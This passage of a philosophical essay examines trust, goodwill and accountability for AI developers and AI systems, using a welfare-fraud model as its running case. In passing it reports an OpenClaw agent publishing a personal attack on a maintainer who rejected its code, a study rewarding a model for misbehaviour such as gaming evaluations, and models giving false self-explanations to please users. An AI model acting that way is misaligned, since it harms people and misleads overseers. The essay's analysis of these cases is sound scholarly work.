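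| Unskilled and caring | It sincerely believed that a model with 95% accuracy would be right about 95% of the people it flagged | That it took on work it could not do | No more fraud models until an outside examiner approves its work |
| Skilled and indifferent | It knew that about 85% of flags would be wrong, but recommended stopping payments at once because that made the product look more profitable | That it knowingly disregarded people like her | A penalty larger than its profit |
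| Unskilled and indifferent | It never tried to find out whether the model worked | That it was unfit for the work and didn't care | Both |

All four firms owe some repair. They should correct the model and help the agency find everyone else it wrongly flagged. Compensation depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, all four would pay the same amount, because a developer's good intentions don't reduce her rent arrears. Under a fault-based rule, the skilled and caring firm would owe nothing, and the other three would pay.

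The larger differences are in apology and blame. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that people resent an injury largely because of the attitude it expresses. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will normally resent only the second. Strawson was interested in whether other people's actions show goodwill or, in a phrase Bennett quotes, "contempt, indifference, or malevolence". It is therefore fair to resent both indifferent firms, although neither wanted to hurt anyone.

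Penalties do much more to improve the skilled but indifferent firm than the unskilled but caring one. The indifferent firm could have protected claimants but had no motive to, and a large enough penalty gives it one. The caring firm already wanted to get the decisions right but didn't know how, so it needs training, supervision or a ban. If a regulator fines it without checking its work, the fine may only leave it with less money to hire someone competent.

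Baier remarks that "Incompetence is more easily remedied than ill will", and people tend to forgive it more readily. But good intentions are little help in deciding whether to depend on someone again. Hawley cites Meena Krishnamurthy's work on Martin Luther King Jr., who recognised that people could be untrustworthy because they were well-meaning but ineffective, as well as because they were determinedly hostile to Black people. King's distrust, which extended to white moderates, was one reason he planned direct action in Birmingham, Alabama, instead of waiting for gentler methods to work.

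Outsiders can find it hard to tell a lack of goodwill from a lack of competence. OpenAI could have warned Australia late about the Medicare breach because it cared but was badly organised, or because it gave the matter a low priority. The best evidence is often what an organisation does once someone points out a problem. A firm that cared would want to stop the wrong flags once it learned about them. If the firm kept selling the same model after that, its earlier mistake would start to look like indifference.

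The firm in the second case may also have less goodwill than it appears to. People who care about an outcome usually try to find out whether they can achieve it. A firm that sincerely wished claimants well would probably have asked a statistician what its 95% figure meant. As Mayer and colleagues say, competence and goodwill can vary separately, but prolonged, avoidable incompetence is evidence of a lack of concern.

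### Can someone with ill will be accountable?

Answering for harm requires neither goodwill nor competence at the task. Suppose one of the firm's engineers despises people on benefits and secretly sets the model to flag more of them. Nobody who knew this would trust him, but he is the easiest person in the case to hold accountable, because he understood what he was doing, controlled it and meant the harm. If accountability required goodwill, the worst wrongdoers would escape it. Nor does a lack of skill excuse the unskilled firm, which has to answer for taking on the work.

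Perhaps accountability needs only the *capacity* for goodwill. The engineer could have treated the claimants' interests as a reason to leave the model alone, and he chose not to, which is why it makes sense to resent him but not a storm. Strawson held that when people see someone as incapable of ordinary human relationships, as with a very young child, they tend to suspend resentment and think instead about how to manage or treat them. Shoemaker similarly ties judgments of accountability to a person's regard for others.

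The hard case is someone who fully understands rules and penalties but cannot care about other people for their own sake, as may be true of some psychopaths. He could explain his actions to a tribunal, listen to its judgment, pay compensation and behave better in future to avoid punishment, so every stage of Bovens's process could go ahead. He could say he was sorry, but he could not mean it in the way his victim would want.

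This suggests that different parts of accountability need different capacities. Giving explanations, paying compensation and responding to penalties require an actor that can understand a demand and adjust its conduct to meet it. A sincere apology requires a capacity for goodwill, and resentment presupposes that its target has that capacity. Someone who thinks resentment is the core of accountability will conclude that the psychopath isn't accountable. But it seems too strict to say that nobody had been held accountable if the claimant got her money back, had her rent arrears paid and saw the model withdrawn, even if nobody's attitude changed.

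Goodwill still affects how well the process works. An actor that answers only out of fear has a reason to disclose as little as it can, so the forum needs the power to inspect records and question witnesses. An actor with goodwill may volunteer facts the forum didn't know to ask for and look for other victims before anyone complains. A tribunal facing the hostile engineer has to get this information from him or find it elsewhere.

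### Can a company have goodwill?

Most AI developers are companies, and it is unclear whether a company can care about anybody. Hawley doubted that people could trust groups rather than merely rely on them. According to Bennett, her main ethical argument was that resentment and similar attitudes towards groups are out of place. When people seem to resent a company, they may really resent some of its members or the society that allowed its behaviour.

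In the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP's negligence killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico. Many people were angry with BP itself, which makes the case a natural counterexample to Hawley's view. Bennett gives two arguments on Hawley's side. The first is that people who resent a wrongdoer want it to feel the pain of those it has wronged, and a company can't feel anything. The second draws on Strawson's point that people resent being treated with ill will or disregard. BP's negligence may have come from incompetence, internal dysfunction or cutting corners for profit, and Bennett thinks none of these involves a personal slight.

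Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply to the first argument by saying that a company can have something that functions like guilt, even without conscious feelings. It might acknowledge the wrong, make amends and change how it makes decisions. Sareh Pouryousefi and Jonathan Tallant reply to Hawley with data on attitudes to British banks, which they take to show that people are often angry with the banks and not just with bankers. This is good evidence that people feel such anger, but weaker evidence that it is appropriate, since people also get angry with objects, such as printers, that cannot deserve it.

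The second argument seems mistaken about profit. Strawson's list includes indifference, and an organisation that saves money by exposing workers to a serious risk treats their lives as less important than the saving. It need not have anything against them as individuals. Parents can resent a drunk driver who hits their child, even though he usually has nothing against the child.

Bennett accepts much of Hawley's case about resentment but still thinks people can trust groups. In his view, the group must be able to make commitments, deliver on them and respond to reasons that other people give it. A company that chooses to run a factory commits itself to obeying pollution law. It can work out what the law requires, and neighbours can point out when it is falling short. None of this requires the company to have feelings. Trusting the company also involves more than trusting its staff, because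 its bureaucracy can prevent even excellent people from doing what it has promised.

A forum mostly needs these same capacities from a company. The firm in the benefits case can sign a contract, test a model and change its advice when a tribunal criticises it. So it can be accountable even if Hawley was right that it is not a proper object of trust.

It is harder to say whether a company can have goodwill, but we can inspect some of the evidence, because a company's procedures partly reflect its priorities. A firm might refuse to release a model that wrongly flags too many honest people, and give someone with no sales targets the authority to enforce this. If it kept the rule even when that meant losing a contract, it would be giving weight to claimants' interests. It is hard to rule out that the firm was only protecting its reputation, but the same is true of many individuals, and that explanation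 becomes less plausible the more the firm gives up in cases the public would never have heard about.

Bennett gives an example of people relying on companies without any such evidence. During the Covid pandemic, someone could disapprove of drug companies that cared only about profit and still rely on them to develop a vaccine quickly, because profit gave them a reason to hurry. Such reliance works when a company's interests and the public's happen to coincide. In the benefits case they don't, because the agency pays for the model and the claimant is harmed by its mistakes.

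*The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness* (Clark, 2024) argues that organisations can be trustworthy, that being a business makes this difficult, and that regulation should take over where efforts to increase trustworthiness fail. A regulator could require the firm to report how many of its flags turn out to be wrong and to pay a share of the resulting losses. The firm would then have a reason to reduce wrong flags, whether or not it cared about the people affected.

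## Can an AI system be trustworthy if it has no goodwill?

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", applying the word to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual argument for this view, which is that trustworthiness requires goodwill, some other suitable motive or a moral obligation to the person who trusts, and AI systems have none of these. On this view, it would also be a mistake to call AI systems *un*trustworthy, as we might call a person with ill will, because neither word applies to them.

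### Ryan's argument that AI can only be reliable

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives a detailed version of the argument. Ryan lists five conditions for one person, A, to trust another, B, to do something, and asks whether an AI system could take B's place.

| Condition | Can an AI system meet it? |
|---|---|
| A is confident that B will do it | Yes. Passengers can be confident that a self-driving car will get them home |
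| A believes that B is competent to do it | Yes. Chess programs were once weak players and now beat champions |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Yes. A bank's AI can cost a customer money |
| A may feel betrayed if B fails | No. A can only be disappointed |
| A thinks B has the right motive, such as goodwill or a commitment to their relationship | No |

Ryan illustrates the fourth condition with an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control. He feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, because its program left it no alternative. Ryan thinks the same is true of a broken lift or a dog that tears up the sofa.

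The fifth condition has two versions. If trust depends on goodwill, the trusted party must be moved by the fact that someone is counting on them. Ryan accepts that engineers could program an AI to imitate this, but thinks nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. If trust depends on a commitment to the relationship, the trusted party must be a suitable target for blame, and he thinks AI is not. Some theorists drop the fifth condition and define trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do. AI can meet that definition, but Ryan says it describes only reliance. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

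He also warns that calling AI trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who make and use it. He thinks carmakers would probably blame crashes on a car's own decisions if they could, because they could then release cars sooner. In his view, the organisations that develop, deploy and use a system should answer when it fails. This holds even when the AI is part of a large organisation. eBay buyers can trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud, but they only rely on its algorithms. If an algorithm harms a buyer, the people who failed to take precautions have broken the buyer's trust.

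Companies do sometimes try to shift responsibility this way, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. But calling a system trustworthy doesn't have to shift responsibility, just as a climber can call a rope trustworthy and still blame the manufacturer if it snaps.

### Can an AI have obligations?

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that theories of trustworthiness based on motives are too narrow. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy even when they know it has no will of its own. Simion and Kelp hold that something is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations. Trustworthiness therefore comes in degrees, and the context determines how strong the disposition must be for something to count as trustworthy.

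An AI's obligations come from two kinds of function. Its design function is whatever its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function is whatever systems of its type have done that benefited people and helps explain why such systems still exist. A heart has only an etiological function, to pump blood, while a knife has both kinds. If the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority.

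Simion and Kelp's main example compares two systems for diagnosing cancer. One can recognise common tumours, but the designers of the other left this ability out. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Both systems work exactly as their designers intended, so both fulfil their design functions.
2. People go on using such systems because they find tumours, so finding tumours is also their etiological function.
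3. The second system cannot find common tumours, so it fails to meet this obligation, which overrides its design.
4. The first system is therefore more trustworthy as a diagnostic tool, although neither has any goodwill.

The example is also a problem for applying Hawley's theory of commitments to AI. If an AI's only commitments are to do what its designers intended, the second system has broken none of them. Simion and Kelp add that functions explain why different systems must meet different requirements. A credit-scoring system should explain its decisions because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. They think a diagnostic system may not have to explain its diagnoses to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

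Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles and who survives because she is good at it. She has a design function and an etiological function, but no obligation to navigate. Choi sees no reason why navigation software should be different.

In *Trustworthy AI*, their reply to Choi and three other critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) say that having a function doesn't oblige a thing to fulfil it in all circumstances. A satnav ought to guide drivers only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so one that nobody installs in a car has not breached any obligation.

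This reply misses the main point of the objection. The engineered navigator would owe nobody directions even if she were healthy, rested and sitting in a car. Kelp and Simion could add that a person may reject a purpose someone else gave her, while software has no other purposes. But that only shows that there is a standard for judging software. If software fails to meet it, people have reason to say that something has gone wrong, as they do when a ladder that "ought" to hold breaks, but it doesn't follow that the software owes them an explanation.

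### Systems that do the wrong job well

J. Adam Carter raises a different problem, using YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. If every function creates obligations, the recommender would be fully trustworthy as long as it did this perfectly, even while promoting conspiracy theories. Simion and Kelp could avoid this by counting only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours. But then AlphaCode, which writes useful computer code, could not be trustworthy either.

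Kelp and Simion count every function, so they accept that the recommender may be trustworthy at keeping people watching. It is not trustworthy at preventing the spread of conspiracy theories, because that is not its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders, and who is a trustworthy gang member even though his actions are terrible.

Rune Nyrup, who shares Carter's concern, would derive an AI's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the social practices it takes part in. Kelp and Simion object that this would apply moral norms to too many things. Factory machines, for example, have taken over human jobs without becoming subject to moral norms. Kelp and Simion think moral norms govern the people who decide whether to use the recommender and how to modify it.

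The benefits case shows a drawback of this position. If agencies keep using fraud models because they catch fraud, a model that catches 90% of it might well be a trustworthy fraud detector, even though it also flags 4,950 honest people. Calling it trustworthy would tell a wrongly flagged claimant very little. But Kelp and Simion's position applies moral norms to the people who use and modify the model, so it is natural to conclude that those people should answer for the harm. Ryan reaches much the same conclusion without calling the model trustworthy.

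The disagreement about the word may still have practical effects. Kelp and Simion point out that AI is now much better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers, and that patients may refuse to rely on a system they don't trust. This is a good reason to give patients evidence of the system's accuracy, but a weaker reason to adopt a particular definition of trust, since patients could accept the evidence whatever they call their attitude to the system.

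### Trusting the people and institutions around the AI

Fei Song defends the goodwill requirement but applies it to the network of people and machines in which an AI operates. According to Kelp and Simion, she thinks people can and should trust a network if its members who are capable of goodwill have it and its other parts are reliable. When the system fails, this approach directs attention to the people in the network, but the victim would still have to find out which of them to ask.

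Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works reliably, as can happen with systemic racism. Suppose kind and careful engineers train the benefits model on old investigations, most of them in poor districts. The model might then flag people in those districts more often, and kind and careful officials might act on the flags. Song's proposal seems to imply that the residents should trust this network.

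Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, presented an institutional account at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. They think existing accounts face a dilemma: either only full moral agents can be trustworthy, or trustworthiness is no different from reliability. To avoid both outcomes, they treat an AI as a complex system that forms part of an institution. They consider only systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment, which would include the benefits model. Such a system is trustworthy if it has three features:

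- It is competent at the task it has been given.
- It responds to the morally important facts about the situation in which it is used.
- It gives the public evidence of its competence and responsiveness.

In the benefits case, the first condition concerns how many frauds the system catches and how many honest people it flags. The second concerns whether it considers facts such as a recent move that might innocently explain a mismatched address, or a claimant's need for the money to pay her rent. The agency could meet the third by publishing its error rates and independent reviews of its decisions. The Dutch SyRI system would have failed this third condition, because the State would not show the risk model even to the judges.

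This account is more useful to the claimant than the others because it covers everyone the system affects, including people who do not use it. It also gives grounds for criticising the well-meaning network that flags too many people in poor districts, since the network fails to respond to an important fact about its own data. But the model might supply only the competence, while officials notice the morally important facts and managers publish the evidence. It would then be more accurate to call the agency, rather than the AI, trustworthy, and Ryan already accepts that people can trust organisations.

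Purves and colleagues analyse trustworthiness rather than assign responsibility, but their account fits well with making the institution answer for failures, because an agency that can respond to reasons can also give reasons for what it did.

### Is it enough to communicate reliability?

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) agree with Ryan that AI cannot be morally trustworthy. They think a trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons, which requires it to feel or understand the force of moral norms. They add that this ability would not make an AI more useful to the people who depend on its advice.

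Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It gives each case a score, such as 18 out of 20, based on the likelihood that child welfare services will be involved in the long term. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory. In other cases, a staff member called a screener decides how much weight to give the score.

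The screener needs to know when the score is likely to be wrong. Dorsch and Deroy argue that giving the tool a conscience would not help, since even a morally perfect colleague could misjudge the risk to a child. Emotions would not help much either. If the tool reported that it gave a family a high score out of fear, the screener would still have to find out what it was afraid of and whether the fear was justified.

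Dorsch and Deroy would instead add a second score that indicates how reliable the first one is. A screener should take a score of 18 more seriously if its confidence score is 80% than if it is 20%. The tool should also show the reasons for its confidence score. For example, it might show that a parent's recent drug charges were decisive, and that confidence would fall to 20% without them. Dorsch and Deroy cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on an AI.

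One measure they suggest is the F1 score, which combines precision (the proportion of flags that are correct) with recall (the proportion of frauds that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benefits model has a precision of 900/5,850, or about 0.15, and a recall of 900/1,000, or 0.9. Its F1 score is therefore about 0.26 out of 1, which is a much better warning to the agency than the claim that the model is 95% accurate. But the score is the same for every claimant. An official deciding one case needs the probability that this claim is fraudulent, and evidence that such estimates have been accurate in the past. Dorsch and Deroy also mention methods that produce a probability for each case, which suit their proposal better.

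Even an accurate probability may be for the wrong outcome. The Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family, not whether a child is in danger. If officials watch some families more closely, the tool's predictions could be accurate partly because of that extra attention. Screeners have also noticed that the score rises with repeated allegations, even when parents in a custody dispute are reporting each other. A reliability score might not reveal either problem.

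Dorsch and Deroy call the AI only a "quasi-partner", because a real partnership arguably requires joint responsibility. The people who make and use the AI must therefore answer for its failures. Reliability scores could make this fairer by giving officials the knowledge they need. But they could also make it easier to blame an official who had the score on her screen but only a few minutes to consider it. The firm should answer for the accuracy of the scores, and the agency for whether its staff had time to use them.

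The proposal applies to systems whose developers can test them against known correct answers. Dorsch and Deroy accept that trust has a role when nobody has a record of doing the task. In their example, someone who has never cut hair offers to cut their partner's. The partner might reasonably agree, knowing this person will at least be careful. AI agents now do many tasks that nobody has tested them on, so a substitute for this kind of goodwill would be valuable.

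### Do models trained on stated values change the argument?

Developers now train general-purpose models to follow published descriptions of how the models should behave. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes such documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which contain rules but also encourage traits such as curiosity, honesty and care. Anthropic's document explains that judgment "can adapt to novel situations" in ways that fixed rules cannot. If the training works, it could serve some of the same purposes as goodwill in the haircut example.

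This would not change Ryan's conclusion. He already allowed that engineers might give an AI something like motives, and objected that nothing would matter to it. It makes more difference to Simion and Kelp's account. If a firm designs an agent to give weight to everyone its decisions affect, doing so becomes one of the agent's design functions. An agent that ignored the interests of honest claimants would then fail in one of its obligations, even if it caught plenty of fraud. However, if agencies kept using such agents only because they saved money, saving money would become the agents' etiological function, and it might override the function the designers intended.

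Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that training a model to be honest makes sense only if it is appropriate to treat the model as a person. They define an honest act as one that gives someone good reasons to trust the agent to cooperate with them in a shared activity. On their view, people can trust only what they can appropriately treat as a person, so a mere tool can be neither honest nor dishonest. Anthropic's document treats its model, Claude, as something people could trust, which is at least consistent with asking it to be honest. By contrast, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be safe partly because it lacked agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think he should call it reliable instead of honest. They do not decide whether an AI could ever be a person, and they doubt Simion and Kelp's claim that a tool can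 have obligations.

They also point out that what honesty requires depends on the speaker's role and the purpose of the conversation. People need less information about the weather when deciding whether to go for a walk than when choosing a climbing route. The roles of AI systems are often unclear. An agent that handles a benefit claim might be working for the agency, helping the claimant, or both. Training it to be honest would not settle whether it should volunteer evidence that supports the claim.

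Other researchers avoid questions about what a model is like inside. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, discuss AI that gathers and shapes human knowledge. They would base trust in it on properties people can verify: competence, openness to being proved wrong, and behaviour that reflects intellectual virtues.

But good behaviour can be misleading. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Melanie, who helps someone in order to win their trust and steal their money later. Each helpful act looks like a reason to trust her. Evidence about a model's character therefore needs to include how it behaves when it could gain by behaving badly.

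*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on a document of rules that included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They checked how well it had learned the rules, then gave it further training that rewarded misbehaviour. They compared three versions of the document. One gave no reasons for the rules, another told the model to follow them because the document assigned them, and the third derived most of them from a more basic value, a preference for America. The researchers chose this value partly because the model did not already have it.

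The experiment resembles watching whether a firm keeps a safety rule when doing so loses it a contract. But the firm has to resist a temptation, whereas rewards during training change the model itself. A model that still followed its rules afterwards would have the durable disposition that Simion and Kelp's account requires, though this would not show that it cared about anyone.

If a model fails to act on its stated values, the developer is the obvious party to answer for it, since it wrote the values down, designed the training and decided the results were good enough. The deployer still has to answer for giving the model power over people's payments. Suppose a firm trained an agent to care about honest claimants, and the agent stopped a claimant's payments without checking her file. To answer her complaint, the firm would have to explain how it had tested whether the agent would check,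 and pointing to the word "care" in its stated values would not be enough.

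## Could an AI system itself be held accountable?

Sparrow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* the usual view that machines cannot be moral agents and that a human must therefore always answer for what they do. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues instead, in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, that an AI system could be accountable if it were committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. He proposes a way to test for such commitments and thinks today's language models have only weak ones.

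### Commitment and conformity

Conforming to a norm only requires behaving as it says. Fleig-Goldstein, following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, says that people committed to a norm are ready to accept criticism when they fall short and to try to do better. For example, someone can be committed to fighting climate change while admitting that they do too little about it. This gives four possibilities, since someone can show both conformity and commitment, only conformity, only commitment, or neither.

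| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to the norm** | A moral agent, who can deserve praise | Accountable, and blameworthy unless there is an excuse |
| **Not committed to the norm** | Merely conforms, and deserves no praise | Incompetent, and not accountable |

Criticising a committed agent makes sense because the agent can recognise the failure as a failure and correct it. A system with no commitment can't do this, which explains the last cell. If the fraud model in the benefits case flags an honest claimant, there is no point in reproaching it, but people can repair it or stop using it, as they would a faulty calculator.

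One way to find commitments would be to look inside a system for beliefs about what it ought to do. Fleig-Goldstein thinks this won't be feasible for the foreseeable future. Researchers have tried to read beliefs from the internal activity of language models, but their methods can fail when a sentence is changed simply by adding "not". He therefore looks for evidence of commitments in behaviour.

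### The test for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein's test is for what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep performing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. These limits, or "constraints", are anything about a system that holds back its performance, including a small memory, too little time or misleading information in its instructions. A rule of thumb that works well for a chess program that looks five moves ahead may be a poor choice if the program can look fifty ahead. A program with meta-reflection would then change its approach.

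Suppose the benefits agency gives an AI agent 200 flagged claims a month, of which 170 are honest. Withholding an honest claimant's payment costs her $500, and paying a fraudster costs the agency $500. The agent's goal is to minimize the total loss. It normally has time to check every claim before payday, and its checks are always right. Experimenters then halve its time, so 100 claims remain unchecked on payday, of which about 85 are honest.

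| Strategy | Loss with time to check all 200 | Loss with time to check only 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold each payment until a check clears it | $0 | $42,500 |
| Make each payment unless a check has found fraud | $0 | $7,500 |

Two agents that both withheld payments would look equally good in a normal month. When time ran short, only an agent that switched to making payments would pass this part of the test. Experimenters could then try other changes, such as giving the agent better records or falsely telling it that nearly all unchecked claims are fraudulent.

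The bounds of a system's commitment are the conditions under which it stops adapting. Fleig-Goldstein compares three vegans. One eats meat whenever a restaurant offers nothing else, another would eat it only if starving on a desert island, and the third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if every condition that breaks it also breaks the other, but not the reverse. By this definition, some commitments can't be ranked. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social embarrassment, neither is more committed.

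He finds limited commitments in language models. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if the user insisted, while GPT-4 stuck to the right answer. By contrast, when image generators drew an elephant after being asked for a room without one, many would apologise and then draw another. The first elephant was just a mistake, but the failure to learn from repeated correction counts against having a commitment at all.

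Accountability requires a commitment strong enough for the role, and this depends on the reasons for a system's failures. Fleig-Goldstein imagines drivers who miss a change in the speed limit:

- A driver distracted by another car's dangerous overtaking has an **excusable** limit, and does not deserve a ticket.
- A driver upset about work has a **forgivable** one, and deserves a ticket but can keep the licence.
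- A driver who repeatedly misses signs because of drink has a limit that **undermines competence**, and should lose the licence.

He thinks the distinction depends mainly on whether the agent can reasonably improve. AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways, such as losing track of information in the middle of a long document, so people will have to reconsider which failures to tolerate.

### Is meta-reflection necessary and sufficient?

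Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system has a commitment if and only if it has meta-reflection. If meta-reflection is sufficient, commitments are very common. He accepts that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it fetched its own bread when it ran out and ordered more online when the bread box was empty. He adds that weak commitments do not make something a responsible agent. But a more persistent toaster would not be a responsible agent either. Even if it made toast in a power cut, it would be absurd to demand an apology from it for burnt toast.

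The test can also leave it unclear what a system is committed to. An agent whose only aim was to avoid complaints might make the same switch as one that gave weight to honest claimants, because honest people complain when their payments stop. Experimenters could separate the two by including claimants who have no way to complain, but there will always be other aims to rule out. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system that recycles only to win people's trust and manipulate them later still has a limited commitment to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceive. That may describe its behaviour correctly, but Bilgrami had a much more demanding kind of commitment in mind.

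*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that good answers to moral problems do not show that a model has moral understanding or concern. Even a perfect test of a system's capacities might not settle who is accountable. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes agency as a standing that people confer within their shared practices. On this view, a system that passed every test would still lack that standing until people conferred it, much as a qualified applicant isn't a company director until someone appoints them.

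A different problem with the "only if" half is that people who care deeply about a norm often adapt badly. A new official devoted to treating claimants fairly might keep withholding payments under time pressure because she never thought of the alternative. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that the official's inexperience is a further limit, and that she would improve once someone explained the problem. But that reply relies mostly on her readiness to learn from correction, which seems a better requirement than finding the best strategy unaided.

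His table also implies that people are not accountable for breaking norms they have no commitment to. But the hostile engineer who secretly sets the model to flag more claimants is plainly accountable, even though he has no commitment to treating them fairly. Fleig-Goldstein regards persistent failures of this kind as a lack of capacity, and would exclude such people from positions of trust without holding that they deserve punishment. He admits that others may want to separate the incompetent from the irredeemably blameworthy. A natural way to do this is to require only the *capacity* for commitment, which the engineer has and the fraud model lacks.

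### Can a machine act for reasons?

Someone who answers for an action has to justify it. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute presents the argument that a machine cannot do this, because it can at best describe what caused its action. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She argues that the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it is only following an instruction. She adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons.

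Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies a similar argument to language models:

1. Only an agent that can hold commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Holding a commitment requires having thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and regarding one's actions as one's own.
3. Language models can do neither.
4. Therefore, language models cannot be morally responsible.

Keshet compares a model's words to a thermometer reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A language model calculates probabilities for the next word and picks one, partly at random. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice. A model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

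The best reply is that acting for reasons may require less than this. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that weak responsiveness to reasons is enough, and that current language models arguably show some. Véliz's claim about persuasion is out of date, since users now regularly change what a model does by pointing out a fact or an objection. Keshet would call this statistical pattern-matching, but that description does not rule out acting for reasons, just as describing human decisions as cells firing does not. Inconsistency does not settle the matter either, because people are also inconsistent. It matters more whether a model can reconcile two conflicting statements when someone points them out, and whether it then acts accordingly. Experimenters can test this.

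This reply does not establish that anything matters to a model. But a victim may be able to get a justification even if that question stays open. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes the reasons that motivated a decision from the reasons that support it, and argues that a justification needs only the supporting reasons. Evidence that a claimant had hidden income could justify stopping her payments, whatever caused the system to stop them. The agency could give her that justification just as well as the system could.

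### Would sanctions mean anything to it?

Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, because only a being that values freedom can lose something by it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) count the inability to bear sanctions among the conditions that make accountability impossible, and doubt that better engineering can remove it. One of the 27 AI professionals they interviewed said that punishing a machine is probably inadequate if you can't rehabilitate it.

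Defenders can reply that sanctions have several purposes. Gogoshin surveys theories that blame and punishment deter wrongdoing, teach people to notice moral reasons, protest against a wrong or make clear what repair the wrongdoer owes. Sanctions could serve some of these purposes even if the system had no feelings. A system might take more care if it could predict that it would lose access to claimants' accounts after making errors, and it might learn from criticism. Experiments could test whether it did. Victims could also protest against what the system had done, though protesting to something without feelings might not satisfy them.

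Much of what people might call sanctioning an AI is maintenance. Retraining a model that wrongly stops payments is like fixing a lift, unless the model can understand the criticism and use it. It is also hard to decide what to sanction, because suspending one copy of an agent achieves little if thousands of identical copies carry on working.

### Does blame need someone who can feel?

Véliz's main objection is that algorithms are not sentient. She compares them to moral zombies, imaginary creatures that act exactly like people but feel nothing. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like, and that values are at most items on a list to an AI that feels nothing. She also points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse, as evidence that intelligence alone does not produce moral agency.

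*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) offers the best reply. It divides moral agency into four capacities (acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them) and argues that none requires consciousness. For example, people can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. A being without feelings could also know that pain is bad, that those in pain want it to stop, and what tends to cause it. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. It is hard to see why people shouldn't hold it responsible just because it has no feelings.

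Véliz can answer that people understand the octopus only because they have felt some pain of their own. Semler argues that this small amount of experience contributes little to their understanding, but concedes that the argument is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler also accepts that it won't persuade those who think emotions are central to responsibility. If blame is a demand for remorse, an unfeeling system can never meet it, but like a psychopath it might still explain itself and repair the harm.

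### Would blaming the machine protect its makers?

People already use computers as scapegoats, and Véliz warns that treating algorithms as moral agents would let designers and users escape blame and encourage them to be reckless. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which an AI agent was the only visible culprit. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for operating AI agents, and offered code to the volunteers who maintain a popular programming library. When one of them rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. It had a human-looking identity on several websites, and its operator remained unidentified for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

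In principle, blaming an AI agent need not protect the people behind it. Kiener argues that responsibility is not divided among those who share it, so an operator would be just as responsible if the agent were blamed too. The law can also prevent operators from shifting blame, as California does by barring defendants from arguing that an AI caused a harm autonomously. In practice, though, if everyone had settled for condemning the OpenClaw agent, nobody would have had much reason to look for its operator, who could have prevented the attack. A sensible safeguard would be to treat an AI system as accountable only if people can also identify who deployed it.

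### Can an AI give a true account of itself?

An accountable agent has to explain what it did. Language models readily produce explanations, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Asking a model to explain its answer may change how it decides, and the model may give a false reason because the user seems to want to hear it.

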